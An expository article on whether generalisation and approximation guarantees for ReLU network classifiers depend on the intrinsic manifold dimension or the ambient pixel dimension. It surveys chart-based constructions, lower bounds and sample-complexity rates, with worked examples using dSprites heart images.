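# Do generalisation guarantees for neural classifiers depend on the intrinsic or the ambient dimension of the data?

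## What the question asks: two dimensions and three ways a guarantee can depend on them

A neural classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat". Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which engineers set by training the classifier on labelled examples. A generalisation guarantee is a theorem that, with enough examples and a network of suitable size, the trained classifier will make few errors on new inputs from the same source. The number of examples needed often depends on the number of coordinates in an input, and a colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million coordinates. At that size, the general-purpose theorems require more examples than anyone could collect.

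*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) describes the manifold hypothesis as the claim that many image and text datasets lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold inside the high-dimensional space, and notes that researchers still debate whether it holds. If it does, the number of examples needed might grow only with the manifold's dimension. Whether a theorem shows this depends on what it assumes about the manifold and on which part of the bound one looks at.

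### One family of pictures

A 64 by 64 pixel picture of a white heart on a black background has 4,096 brightness values, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 axes. This number of coordinates is the ambient dimension, D. If the heart can only be shifted sideways, shifted up or down, enlarged and turned, four numbers determine the picture completely. The intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally, which here is four. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, build test data of this kind from dSprites, a standard collection of images of hearts, squares and ellipses. Sixteen settings for each of the four controls give 65,536 pictures per shape.

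The heart pictures form a manifold, a set that looks like flat d-dimensional space near each of its points. A curve is a manifold with d = 1 and a surface is one with d = 2. A chart gives d coordinates to each point in one patch of the manifold. The hearts have four coordinates, two for position, one for size and one for angle. A single chart cannot cover all the hearts, because a full turn brings back the starting picture and the angle would have to jump from 360 to 0 degrees. Two overlapping charts can cover them, and a set of charts that covers a whole manifold is called an atlas. The manifold of hearts also has edges, where size or position reaches its limit, and many theorems exclude manifolds with edges.

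The manifold is curved, so ordinary linear algebra is not enough to find it. An experiment in *Controlling generative models with continuous factors of variations* (2020) shows why. Changing the brightness of an image moves it along a straight line in pixel space, but shifting, scaling or turning it traces a curved path. Photographs of real objects have more controls than the hearts. According to *Investigating Image Manifolds of 3D Objects* (2025), an object's orientation adds three dimensions and a single light source can add two, which is still very few compared with the number of pixels.

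### Counting cells

If every pixel value runs from 0 to 1 and we cut each axis into steps of 0.1, one axis has ten cells, two axes have 100, and the full cube has 10^D. For the small heart pictures that is 10^4,096 cells, far too many for a method that needs an example in each one. Richard Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives a milder case, in which 100 points cover a line at a spacing of 0.01 but a five-dimensional cube needs 10^10 points at the same spacing.

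Nearly all of these cells contain no hearts. Moving the four controls in steps of a tenth gives 10^4 = 10,000 pictures, and the number of cells near the manifold is of the order of 10^d, multiplied by a factor that depends on how far a picture moves in pixel space when a control changes. That factor can be large, but the curse of dimensionality concerns the rate of growth. Halving the spacing multiplies the count by 2^4,096 for the cube and by about 2^4 = 16 for the hearts.

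Mathematicians usually count balls instead of cells. The covering number of a set is the fewest balls of a given radius ε that cover it. For a well-behaved manifold it is of the order of V/ε^d, where V is the d-dimensional volume (length for a curve, area for a surface). Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) point out in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* that, under standard regularity conditions, about this many random samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to put almost every point of the manifold within ε of a sample. But V can be large even when d is small, since a curve has d = 1 even if it winds through much of the cube.

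The Minkowski dimension is the exponent at which the covering number grows as the balls shrink, or the limit of log(covering number)/log(1/ε) as ε goes to zero. It equals d for a smooth manifold, and it also applies to sets that are not manifolds, such as fractals.

Counting controls and counting balls can give different dimensions. *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* (2011) explains that families of images with sharp edges are not differentiable. At unlimited resolution, moving a sharp edge by a small distance t flips a strip of width t from black to white, so the distance between the two pictures grows like √t, which is much larger than t when t is small. A ball of radius ε then covers only about ε² along each control. Four controls therefore need about ε^(−8) balls, which makes the Minkowski dimension 8. Blurring the edges brings it back to 4. To reduce related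 pixel artefacts, Koulakis and Seibold draw their shapes at a higher resolution before shrinking them, and offer an optional blur.

### Reach

Two manifolds with the same dimension and volume can differ in difficulty, because one may bend sharply or almost touch itself. The reach, τ, measures this. It is the largest distance such that every point closer than τ to the manifold has a single nearest point on it.

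A circle of radius r has reach r, because the centre is equally far from every point of the circle and any point closer to the circle has only one nearest point on it. A wire bent into a horseshoe whose ends nearly meet may curve gently everywhere, but the point midway across the gap, or bottleneck, has two nearest points, one on each end, so the reach is at most half the gap. In *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold*, Aamari, Kim and colleagues (2017) prove that for manifolds without edges, either a bottleneck or a place of high curvature always sets the reach. *The bottleneck degree of algebraic varieties* (2019) gives the reach, τ, as the smaller of the minimum radius of curvature and half the width of the narrowest bottleneck. Some authors instead use 1/τ, which they call the condition number.

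Reach matters because most methods compare inputs by straight-line distance. Two points on opposite sides of the horseshoe's gap can be close in a straight line but far apart along the wire. The same problem arises between classes. If the hearts and the ellipses form two separate pieces, the reach of the whole dataset is at most half the distance between the closest heart and ellipse.

### Networks, targets and risk

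A ReLU network passes its input through a series of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector, and replaces every negative result with zero. This last step, max(0, x), is called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). The final layer omits it.

Network size can mean the number of neurons (the units in the hidden layers) or the number of weights, and *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds* (Jiao, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses separate symbols for the two. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and one output, applied to the heart pictures, has 409,801 weights, counting the added constants, because each neuron has a weight for every pixel. So the number of weights in a theorem may depend on D even when the number of neurons doesn't.

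The network is trained to approximate a target function. With two classes, this can be the probability that a picture is labelled "heart". The smoothness of the target, s, is roughly the number of bounded derivatives it has. With s = 1, the target changes at most in proportion to the distance between inputs, and with s = 2, so does its slope. Smoother targets can be learned from fewer examples.

A loss function assigns a penalty to each wrong answer, and a classifier's risk is its expected loss on a new input. Even the best possible classifier may have a risk above zero, since some pictures are ambiguous. The excess risk is a classifier's risk minus this lowest possible risk. Nobody can compute the true risk from a finite sample, so training uses the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the training examples. The empirical risk minimiser is the network in a given class with the lowest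 empirical risk, whether or not training can find it. Sample complexity is the number of labelled examples that suffices for a given error with a given probability, for instance an excess risk below 0.05 with probability 99%.

Many of the relevant theorems concern regression, where the network estimates a number and the loss is the squared error, but they carry over to classifiers. A network that estimates the probability of "heart" can classify by answering "heart" when the estimate exceeds one half. When this answer differs from the best one, the estimate and the true probability lie on opposite sides of one half. The extra chance of error is then twice the distance from the true probability to one half, which is at most twice the estimation error. A good regression bound therefore gives a classification bound, though a direct analysis sometimes gives a stronger one.

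### Three sources of error

A trained classifier can fall short for three reasons, and an identity in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) splits its excess risk accordingly:

- Approximation error is the excess risk of the best network of the chosen size. It measures what that size cannot express.
- Estimation error is the further risk of the empirical risk minimiser, which has only finite data to go on.
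- Optimisation error is the difference in risk between the network that training produces and the empirical risk minimiser.

The sum is exact but awkward to use because the optimisation term can be negative. Training may stop at a network that fits the examples less well but predicts better. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, use an inequality instead. They measure optimisation error by the gap in empirical risk, and estimation error by the largest gap between true and empirical risk for any network in the class. The excess risk is then at most the approximation error, plus twice the estimation error, plus the optimisation error. The factor of two appears because the proof switches between true and empirical risk twice, once for the trained network and once for the comparison network.

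In the classical analysis, a larger network lowers the approximation error but raises the bound on the estimation error, so theorists choose a size that balances the two. Many such theorems assume the optimisation error is zero, so they apply only to the empirical risk minimiser. A guarantee for a trained network has to bound all three errors, and any of them can depend on D. Even if a small network can represent the right function on the manifold and a modest sample is enough to identify it, gradient descent, the usual training method, may fail to find it.

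### Where the ambient dimension can appear

The standard benchmark for a target of smoothness s on the full cube is a squared error of order n^(−2s/(2s+D)), where n is the number of examples. Because D is in the exponent, the error falls very slowly with n when D is large. On a d-dimensional manifold the hoped-for rate is n^(−2s/(2s+d)), and D may remain as a multiplying factor or not appear at all. The table shows how many examples each form of bound requires to bring the squared error down to 0.1 for the heart pictures, with s = 1 and all other constants set to 1.

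| Where D appears | Form of the error bound | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| In the exponent | n^(−2/(2+D)) | 10^2,049 |
| As an exponential factor | 2^D × n^(−1/3) | about 10^3,702 |
| As a linear factor | D × n^(−1/3) | about 7 × 10^13 |
| Nowhere | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 |

In most papers, a rate that "depends on the intrinsic dimension" is one whose exponent does not contain D. Jiao, Wu and colleagues say explicitly that, for smooth manifolds, the exponent contains the manifold's dimension, while the factor in front can still depend on D, and on the reach and volume. As the sample grows without limit, the exponent eventually matters more than the factor. At practical sample sizes, the factor may matter more, and one that is exponential in D leaves the bound as useless as if D were in the exponent. This is why Jiao, Shen and colleagues worked hard to replace exponential factors with polynomial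 ones.

A constant can also depend on D even when D doesn't appear in its formula. If we redraw the hearts at 128 by 128 pixels, D rises from 4,096 to 16,384 and d stays at 4, but every old pixel becomes four new ones, so distances between pictures double. The four-dimensional volume V grows by a factor of 16, and so does the number of balls of a fixed radius needed to cover the data. A bound that contains only d and V therefore changes with the resolution unless we rescale the distances. Similarly, a theorem that treats volume, reach or the range of the weights as fixed may still depend on D if those quantities change as D grows.

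Some bounds do not involve D, such as those for estimating a manifold's shape from samples, where D is easier to remove than in bounds for classification with a network. Even then, the computer has to read D numbers per example, so the running time still depends on D.

### Other quantities with the same name

Some research uses "intrinsic dimension" for a property of the network's weights. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) restricted training to a random low-dimensional subspace of weight space and looked for the smallest subspace in which the network still performed nearly as well as with unrestricted training. In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) formally define this intrinsic dimension as the smallest dimension at which a random plane in weight space is certain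 to meet the set of solutions.

One of their examples shows how this differs from the dimension of the data. A linear model with many weights is trained on a single example. The solutions form a flat set with one dimension fewer than the weight space, and a random line meets that set with probability one, so the problem's intrinsic dimension is 1. The data are a single point, which has dimension 0. Changing the labels can also change the problem's intrinsic dimension without changing the dimension of the inputs.

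Other researchers measure the dimension of the path that the weights follow during training, or the dimension of the network's internal representations at each layer. Schulte and Rügamer show that common estimates of the representations' dimension are unreliable, because they often rise from one layer to the next even though the true dimension cannot do so in almost all standard networks. A low value for any of these quantities may help explain why a network generalises, but it does not show that the inputs lie on a low-dimensional manifold.

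## Approximation theorems: how large a network must be

An approximation theorem bounds the approximation error, the part of the excess risk that remains with unlimited data and perfect training. It shows that for every target function of a certain kind, some network of a given size comes within ε of the target. The proofs usually construct this network explicitly, so they don't show that training would find it. Most of them bound the uniform error, the largest error at any point of the data set's domain, so the bound holds however the examples are sampled.

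In 2017 Dmitry Yarotsky proved that ReLU networks with about ε^(−D/s) weights can approximate targets of smoothness s on the full D-dimensional cube to within error ε. The photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, have 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, so D is 150,528 and the formula gives a size far beyond any real network. In *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), Chen, Jiang and colleagues proved that on a d-dimensional manifold, d/s replaces D/s in the exponent, and D adds only terms of order D log D.

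### A network built from charts

Suppose the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold without boundary, with volume V and reach τ, and that every coordinate is between −B and B. The target function has smoothness s > 1, measured along the manifold.

The construction first covers the manifold with C balls of radius r, centred on points of the manifold. The part of the manifold inside each ball is called a patch. The radius must be less than half the reach τ, so that every patch is a gently bent copy of a d-dimensional ball. A larger ball might contain two separate pieces of the manifold, such as both arms of a horseshoe, or a piece that curls back over itself. The number of patches, C, is at most about T × V/r^d, where T is the average number of patches that contain a given point. With a good covering, T is roughly proportional to d. If the reach halves, r halves too, and the number of patches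 grows by a factor of 2^d, or 16 when d = 4.

The network then gives each patch d coordinates. It projects the input orthogonally onto the patch's tangent space, the flat d-dimensional space that touches the manifold at the patch's centre, then shifts and rescales the result so that every coordinate is between 0 and 1. Near the north pole of a sphere, the projection keeps x and y and drops z. The projection is linear, so one layer computes it exactly, with at most D × d weights per patch.

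To split the target among the patches, the proof multiplies it by smooth blending functions, each of which is zero outside its own patch and which add up to one everywhere. Each piece of the target is then a function on the d-dimensional unit cube. The proof divides this cube into small cubes of side h and approximates the function in each with a Taylor polynomial, which matches the function and its derivatives at one point. The error is of order h^s, so an error of δ requires h to be about δ^(1/s), which gives about δ^(−d/s) small cubes. The exponent contains d rather than D because the cubes divide a d-dimensional space.

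A polynomial involves multiplication, which a ReLU network can only approximate. Three ReLU neurons can compute a tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying the tent function repeatedly gives sawtooth functions with two, four and eight teeth. Subtracting a quarter of the tent function from x, then a sixteenth of the two-tooth function, a sixty-fourth of the four-tooth function and so on, gives a result that approaches x². Each extra step makes the error four times smaller, so the required network size grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy. The network can then approximate products using ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4.

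The network must also identify which patch contains the input. Points elsewhere on the manifold also project onto a patch's tangent space, where that patch's polynomial would return a meaningless number. Chen and colleagues therefore add a detector for each patch. It computes the squared distance from the input to the patch's centre and passes it through a steep ramp, which is 1 well inside the patch and 0 outside. The ramp gives intermediate values in a thin shell at the patch's edge, but the blending function is nearly zero there, so the resulting error is small.

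The squared distance is a sum of D squares, so each detector contains D squaring subnetworks. Because their errors add up, each must be D times as accurate. Finally, the network multiplies each polynomial by its detector's output and sums the results over all patches.

| Part of the network | Weights, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Projections | C × D × d |
| Patch detectors | C × D × log(CD/ε) |
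| Local polynomials | C × (C/ε)^(d/s) × log(C/ε) |
| Final multiplications | C × log(C/ε) |

### The size bound

Chen and colleagues treat d, s, B, the reach and the volume as fixed. The total number of neurons and weights is then at most a constant times

ε^(−d/s) log(1/ε) + D log(1/ε) + D log D,

and the number of layers is of order log(1/ε) + log D. The next table evaluates the bound for a manifold without edges that has the same dimensions as the heart pictures, D = 4,096 and d = 4. It uses s = 2 and sets all constants to 1.

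| Error ε | Term with d in the exponent | Terms with D | Full cube, ε^(−D/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 230 | 43,500 | 10^2,048 |
| 0.01 | 46,000 | 52,900 | 10^4,096 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 million | 62,400 | 10^6,144 |

At moderate accuracy, most of the network's size is needed to read the pixels and find the right patch. The term with d dominates only when the required error is small.

The constant can be very large because it contains the number of patches, C, which grows like V/τ^d, where τ is the reach. In the proof, the errors of all C patches add up, so each polynomial has to be accurate to about ε/C. The polynomials then need about C^(1+d/s) × ε^(−d/s) weights, ignoring logarithms. With d = 4 and s = 2, this is proportional to C³, so halving the reach multiplies C by 16 and the bound by 16³ = 4,096. A more careful count would reduce the bound, since only the few patches that contain a point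 contribute to the error there, but it would not reduce the number of patches.

### Other constructions with charts

Shaham and co-workers had already used charts in 2018, in a four-layer ReLU network that adds up wavelets, small wave-shaped functions that each cover a limited region. According to the survey *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a network with N wavelets needs on the order of D + dN weights, times a constant that depends on the manifold. D therefore doesn't multiply N, which determines the accuracy. But the theorem covers only targets with two derivatives, and the network size it gives, ε^(−d/2), doesn't improve for smoother ones. With d = 4, s = 4 and ε = 0.01, ε^(−d/2) is 10,000, while ε^(−d/s) is 100.

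Schmidt-Hieber (2019), in *Deep ReLU network approximation of functions on a manifold*, constructed a network with ε^(−d/s) log(1/ε) non-zero weights, all between −1 and 1. The construction also combines coordinates, local functions and blending functions, but the coordinates can be curved. On a circle, for example, the coordinate can be an angle, whereas Chen and colleagues would project onto a tangent line.

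Curved coordinates make the dependence on D worse. The network has to approximate the coordinate maps and the blending functions, which depend on D variables. If these functions have smoothness γ, this takes about ε^(−D/γ) weights, which exceeds ε^(−d/s) unless γ is at least sD/d, or 2,048 derivatives for the dimensions in the table above. Schmidt-Hieber assumes bounded derivatives of every order, so the exponent is still d/s. However, the general theorem in the same paper for functions of D variables includes a factor of (D + γ + 1)^(D+3) in the number of weights, which is more than 10^15,000 for these dimensions. Chen and colleagues avoid this because their projections are exact and their detectors only use squares of single coordinates.

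The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a short version of the chart argument, in which a network of size at most CN log N reaches an accuracy set by N. The book does not specify the constant C, which depends on the manifold, so the bound gives the exponent but not the network size needed for actual images.

### Sets that are not manifolds

Proofs that use charts require the data to lie on a manifold. In *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Nakada and Imaizumi (2019) instead count the small cubes needed to cover the data, so they assume only that the data lie in a set of Minkowski dimension d, which could be a fractal. Their networks with W weights reach an error of order W^(−s/d).

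The construction divides the D-dimensional cube into K^D small cubes, with K about ε^(−1/s). Only on the order of K^d of these contain data, and the network stores one Taylor polynomial for each of those. The proof doesn't use tangent spaces or reach, so the set may have corners or touch itself.

In exchange, the target must be smooth in all D coordinates, not just along the set. The polynomials also have D variables. A quadratic polynomial in four variables has 15 coefficients, but one in 4,096 variables has 8,394,753. The extra coefficients don't affect the exponent, but they add a large factor for images.

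A low Minkowski dimension is sufficient for a small network but not necessary. Schmidt-Hieber considers targets that depend on only some of the coordinates. Suppose we add a border of random pixels to each heart picture. Each random pixel adds one to the Minkowski dimension, but the exponent remains d/s because a network can give the border zero weight.

### Dense networks and memorisation

Most of these constructions use sparse networks, in which nearly all the weights are zero, in a pattern specified in the proof. Nakada and Imaizumi's networks are also extremely wide and shallow. In practice, engineers usually train dense networks, where every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. Nagler and Langer (2026), in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, proved that dense networks with a flexible choice of width N and depth L have an error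 of order (NL)^(−2s/d) on a set of Minkowski dimension d, up to a logarithmic factor in the depth.

The difficult step is looking up the polynomial's coefficients for a small cube once the network has found the corner of the cube that contains the input. On the full cube, a simple formula numbers all K^D corners, and existing methods can use these numbers to retrieve the coefficients. But when only K^d scattered cubes matter, no simple formula numbers just those. Nakada and Imaizumi instead store the coefficients directly in the weights of a very wide network.

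Nagler and Langer instead prove that a dense network can memorise about N²L² separate points and a value for each. It does so as follows:

1. A weighted sum of the D coordinates turns each corner into a single number. For any finite collection of corners, some choice of weights keeps these numbers apart.
2. The proof sorts the numbers into about N²L groups of about L each, ignoring logarithms. For each group, it packs the digits of all the positions into one long number and the digits of all the stored values into another.
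3. The network finds the group that contains the input and produces its two long numbers.
4. Later layers unpack one position at a time and compare it with the input. When they match, the network outputs the value stored with that position.

The packed numbers use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3. This leaves gaps between the numbers, so a continuous function can extract each digit without error.

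The method needs few weights because each can hold many digits. With N = L = 10, the hidden layers have about N²L = 1,000 weights, while N²L² is 10,000. But the number of digits grows with depth, so the theorem assumes weights much more precise than the 16-bit or 32-bit numbers in ordinary networks.

### Lower bounds

No construction can avoid the exponential dependence on d if its weights change continuously as the target changes. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem that DeVore and co-workers proved in 1989, which shows that such a construction needs at least about ε^(−d/s) weights to achieve an error of ε, even on a d-dimensional cube.

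This theorem does not apply to memorisation, because a small change in the target can change the packed digits abruptly. At a fixed width, the depth and number of weights in Nagler and Langer's network are both of order ε^(−d/(2s)), ignoring logarithms. This is the square root of DeVore's bound but still exponential in d.

In *Blessing of Dimensionality for Approximating Sobolev Classes on Manifolds*, Tan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) proved a lower bound that doesn't assume continuity. They measure the complexity of a class of functions by its pseudo-dimension. This is the largest number of points at which thresholds can be chosen so that functions in the class produce every pattern of "above" and "below". For straight lines on a graph it is two. If three thresholds lie on a line, for example, no straight line can pass above the middle one and below the other two.

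The functions to be approximated are Sobolev functions, whose derivatives up to order k are bounded in an average sense. On a compact d-dimensional manifold without boundary, any function class with pseudo-dimension n has an error of at least order (n + log n)^(−k/d) on some of these functions, once n is large enough. For k = 1, Tan and colleagues give an explicit constant that depends on the manifold's dimension, curvature and volume, and on the error measure, but not on the ambient dimension D.

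Their proof fills the manifold with separate balls and puts a small bump on each, either up or down. With m balls, this gives 2^m functions, and a class with a low pseudo-dimension cannot approximate all of them closely. The number of balls grows like V/r^d as their radius r shrinks, which is why d appears in the exponent.

This also limits networks, because a ReLU network with W weights and L layers has a pseudo-dimension of at most order WL log W. For a dense network, WL is about N²L², so Nagler and Langer's network size matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. When k = 1, halving the error requires multiplying the pseudo-dimension by about 2^d. This factor is 16 for d = 4 but about a trillion for d = 40, so approximating functions on a manifold with a few dozen dimensions is still too hard in the worst case.

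Nagler and Langer prove another lower bound, which explains one of the remaining logarithmic factors. They measure the complexity of a class by the logarithm of its covering number, which is roughly the number of bits needed to specify one of its functions to within ε. A class with about ε^(−d/s) bits is enough if the low-dimensional set is known in advance, but a single class that works for every set of Minkowski dimension d needs at least about ε^(−d/s) log(1/ε) bits.

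The additional bits record where the set is. The proof chooses K^d of the K^D small cubes and puts a bump in each. A class that works for every set must represent every such choice, and specifying the choice takes about (D − d) log₂ K bits per cube. With K = 10 and the dimensions of the heart pictures, that is about 13,600 bits to locate each bump. The theorem treats D as fixed, so the location bits appear only as a logarithm of 1/ε.

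All these bounds are for the worst target function of a given smoothness. Nagler and Langer also consider targets made of several simpler functions applied in sequence, each of which may act on a low-dimensional set. The required network size then depends on the step with the largest ratio of dimension to smoothness. It can be much smaller than the worst-case size if, for example, each early step uses only a few pixels.

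### How weak is the dependence on D?

Nagler and Langer do not track their constants, and note that such constants typically grow exponentially with dimension and smoothness. In their theorem, an unspecified constant C(D, s) multiplies both the width and the depth, and appears as an exponent in the bound on the weights. The theorem therefore gives the optimal rate as ε shrinks for a fixed D, but doesn't show that a network of practical size is enough for images.

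One reason the constants can be exponential in D is that even a very small piece of the data can lie near a corner where 2^D grid cubes meet, so a direct count of the relevant cubes can include a factor of 2^D. Another is a smoothing technique that Nagler and Langer adapt from earlier work to correct errors near the cubes' faces. For each coordinate, it takes the median of three values computed at slightly shifted inputs, which requires 3^D evaluations if done directly.

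The bounds of Jiao, Shen and colleagues have factors that are only polynomial in D but require larger networks. In Nagler and Langer's comparison, these networks are larger only by logarithmic factors for the same accuracy on a smooth manifold. On general sets of low Minkowski dimension, both the width and the depth are raised to a power much greater than one. So on such sets, these theorems give either the optimal network size or constants polynomial in D, but not both. Tan and colleagues mention a different approach by Labate and Shi (2023), which relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The lemma states that a random linear map to far fewer coordinates nearly preserves the distances between a finite number of points.

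In Chen and colleagues' bound, the explicit terms in D grow only slightly faster than D, but the reach τ and volume V can also change with D. Doubling the resolution of the heart pictures multiplies V by 16, as noted earlier. If we blur the edges by the same fraction of the picture's width at both resolutions, the reach roughly doubles, so the number of patches, which is proportional to V/τ^4, stays about the same.

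If the edges instead stay one pixel wide, each one-pixel shift changes a completely new set of pixels, so the manifold turns sharply with every pixel of movement. A rough calculation suggests that the number of patches grows in proportion to the number of pixel-sized steps in each control. Doubling the resolution doubles the steps in each of the four controls, which multiplies the number of patches by 16 and D by four. The number of patches is then proportional to D², a factor included in the bound's constant. For images with sharp edges, the claim of weak dependence on D therefore depends on some blurring.

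### Labels that jump

The theorems so far cover smooth functions, but a class label jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between the classes. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output must pass through intermediate values near the boundary. If the two classes touch, the uniform error is at least one half, no matter how large the network is.

One solution is to approximate the probability of each class instead of the label. This probability can be smooth if the classes blend into each other, as when people disagree about ambiguous pictures, and the earlier theorems then apply directly. Approximating the probability doesn't help when a computer program draws hearts and ellipses and labels them with certainty, because the probability is always 0 or 1 and jumps in the same places as the label.

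Another solution is to assume a gap between the classes. If the hearts and the ellipses form separate pieces of the manifold, the label is constant on each piece, so it is perfectly smooth along the manifold. The reach is at most half the gap, so a patch with a radius below τ/2 cannot contain both classes. Instead of using polynomials, the network can detect the patches that belong to one class and add up the detectors' outputs. This takes about C × D × log D weights if we treat the scale of the data as fixed. The bound no longer depends on the required error ε, but C still grows like V/τ^d. A narrow gap makes the reach small, so the network may have to be very large even though the label is simple.

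Another approach allows errors near the boundary and bounds only the average error. Kinn and Petersen (2026) do this for the full cube in *Fast approximation and learning of binary classification tasks in o-minimal structures*, extending a 2018 construction by Petersen and Voigtlaender. An o-minimal structure is a family of sets that excludes endlessly oscillating shapes. Any set on the line in this family is a finite collection of points and intervals. In higher dimensions, regions defined by polynomial inequalities are an example.

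Kinn and Petersen assume that each class consists of a limited number of pieces whose boundaries are graphs of functions with m bounded derivatives. To keep the volume of the mislabelled region to about ε, the network needs about ε^(−(D−1)/m) non-zero weights. The exponent contains D − 1 because the boundary has one dimension fewer than the D-dimensional input cube. The network approximates the boundary to within about ε and makes a steep step there, so it is wrong only in a thin strip. The depth does not depend on ε, and is at most 69 layers for D = 4,096, m = 2 and a class made of one piece. But the number of weights is still exponential in D.

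This theorem also can't be applied directly to data on a manifold. A manifold with d < D has zero volume in the cube, so a network could have zero average error over the cube and still be wrong on every picture of a heart. The average has to be over the manifold. The same construction inside each chart would presumably replace D − 1 with d − 1, but Kinn and Petersen do not prove this.

*Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* describes a related result for labels of the form g(h(x)), where h is a smooth map from D coordinates to d features and g may be discontinuous. The required network size then depends mainly on d rather than D. For the hearts, h might recover the position, size and angle from the pixels, and g might indicate whether the heart is in the left half of the picture.

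Unlike a uniform error, an average error also depends on how often examples fall near the boundary. If the strip where the network is wrong makes up 1% of the manifold's volume, it contains 1% of the examples under uniform sampling. But it could contain nearly all of them if most examples are close to the boundary. One can rule this out by assuming that the density of examples, relative to uniform sampling, is at most ρmax everywhere on the manifold. The strip then contains at most ρmax × 1% of the examples.

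## Statistical theorems: how many labelled examples a network needs

A statistical theorem bounds the estimation error as well as the approximation error, so it gives a number of labelled examples that is enough to find a good network. Most of the theorems below concern the empirical risk minimiser and do not establish whether training would find it.

### Balancing the two errors

Suppose the target has smoothness s on a d-dimensional manifold. A network with W weights can approximate it to within about W^(−s/d), so the squared approximation error is about W^(−2s/d), ignoring constants and logarithms.

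The estimation error grows with the number of weights, W. If we round each weight to b binary digits, there are at most 2^(bW) networks. Choosing the best of M candidates from n noisy examples typically adds a squared error of order log M / n, which here is about bW/n. Since b grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy, the estimation error is of order W/n, up to a logarithmic factor.

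The total, W^(−2s/d) + W/n, is smallest, up to a constant, when the two terms are equal, at W = n^(d/(2s+d)). Both terms are then n^(−2s/(2s+d)), the rate given earlier as the one to hope for on a manifold.

With a million examples, d = 4 and s = 2, the balance is at 1,000 weights, and the squared error is about 0.001. On the full cube, where D = 4,096, the balance is at about 987,000 weights, nearly one per example, and the squared error is 0.99.

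A cruder argument gives a slower rate. It bounds the estimation error by the largest gap, over all networks in the class, between a network's average loss on n examples and its risk. The gap is about 1/√n for a single network, but the bound over the whole class is √(W/n), instead of the earlier W/n. Balancing the two errors then gives a rate of n^(−2s/(4s+d)), as Jiao and colleagues show, which is 0.01 instead of 0.001 in the example.

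The faster rate comes from comparing the network's loss with the target's. A network close to the target has nearly the same squared loss as the target on most examples, so the difference between their average losses fluctuates much less than either average does. If the network's excess risk is r, the difference fluctuates by about √(r/n), which is smaller than r when r exceeds 1/n.

### Regression on a manifold

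Chen and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. Each example is a point on the manifold together with the target's value there, plus random noise that doesn't depend on the point. The network has about log n layers and, up to logarithms, n^(d/(2s+d)) non-zero weights. The expected squared error of the empirical risk minimiser is then at most

c (R² + σ²) (n^(−2s/(2s+d)) + D/n) log³ n,

where R is the largest value of the target, σ measures the noise, and c depends on the manifold, the smoothness and log D.

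The ambient dimension therefore appears in c and in the term D/n. For D = 4,096 and a million examples, D/n is 0.004, four times the main term in the example above. The main term is larger only when n exceeds D², about 17 million.

The theorem doesn't need an upper bound ρmax on the density, because the approximation bound is uniform. The network may still be badly wrong in regions where examples are rare.

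No method can improve on the exponent for all targets of smoothness s. The proof again uses bumps that point either up or down, here of height h^s on patches of width h. A patch receives about nh^d examples, and noise hides the bump's direction if nh^d × h^(2s) is below about one. At h = n^(−1/(2s+d)), any method therefore gets the direction of many bumps wrong, which gives a squared error of about h^(2s) = n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

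This argument requires the examples to be spread over the patches. If nearly all the examples were copies of a few pictures, the problem would be much easier than you would expect from d. Jiao and colleagues therefore suggest requiring, for the lower bound, that the share of the data in any ball of radius r lie between two fixed multiples of r^d.

They also report a result that Nakada and Imaizumi proved for sets that are not manifolds. If the data have Minkowski dimension d, a network achieves the same rate with d replaced by any slightly larger number. The exponent with d itself is the best possible in the worst case over both targets and distributions.

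### A classification theorem

A regression bound also gives a classification bound, but the exponent halves to s/(2s+d) because the average error is at most the square root of the mean squared error. In the example, a mean squared error of 0.001 guarantees an excess classification error of at most 2 × √0.001, or about 0.06.

Classifiers, however, usually minimise the logistic loss. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let f(x) be the network's output on input x. The sign of f(x) is the predicted label. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), which is small when f(x) has the same sign as y and is large in magnitude. If η(x) is the probability that x has label 1, the function with the lowest expected loss is the log-odds, log(η(x)/(1 − η(x))).

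Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Besov Function Approximation and Binary Classification on Low-Dimensional Manifolds*, studied this loss for convolutional residual networks. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the input, which here is a single list of D numbers. A residual block is a group of layers whose output is added to its input. The theorem assumes that:

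- the inputs lie on a compact, smooth d-dimensional manifold with positive reach τ and bounded coordinates;
- the examples are independent draws from one distribution;
- η belongs to a Besov space with smoothness s ≥ d/p + 1.

A Besov space measures a function's smoothness on average. The parameter p controls how much rougher the function can be in a few regions, and p = ∞ requires the same smoothness everywhere. The condition s ≥ d/p + 1 ensures that η changes at most in proportion to distance, even where it is roughest.

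For a suitable class of networks, the empirical risk minimiser then has an expected excess logistic risk of at most

C n^(−s/(2s + 2 max(s, d))) log⁴ n.

The constant C is linear in D log D and also depends on d, s, the reach, the manifold's surface area and the Besov space.

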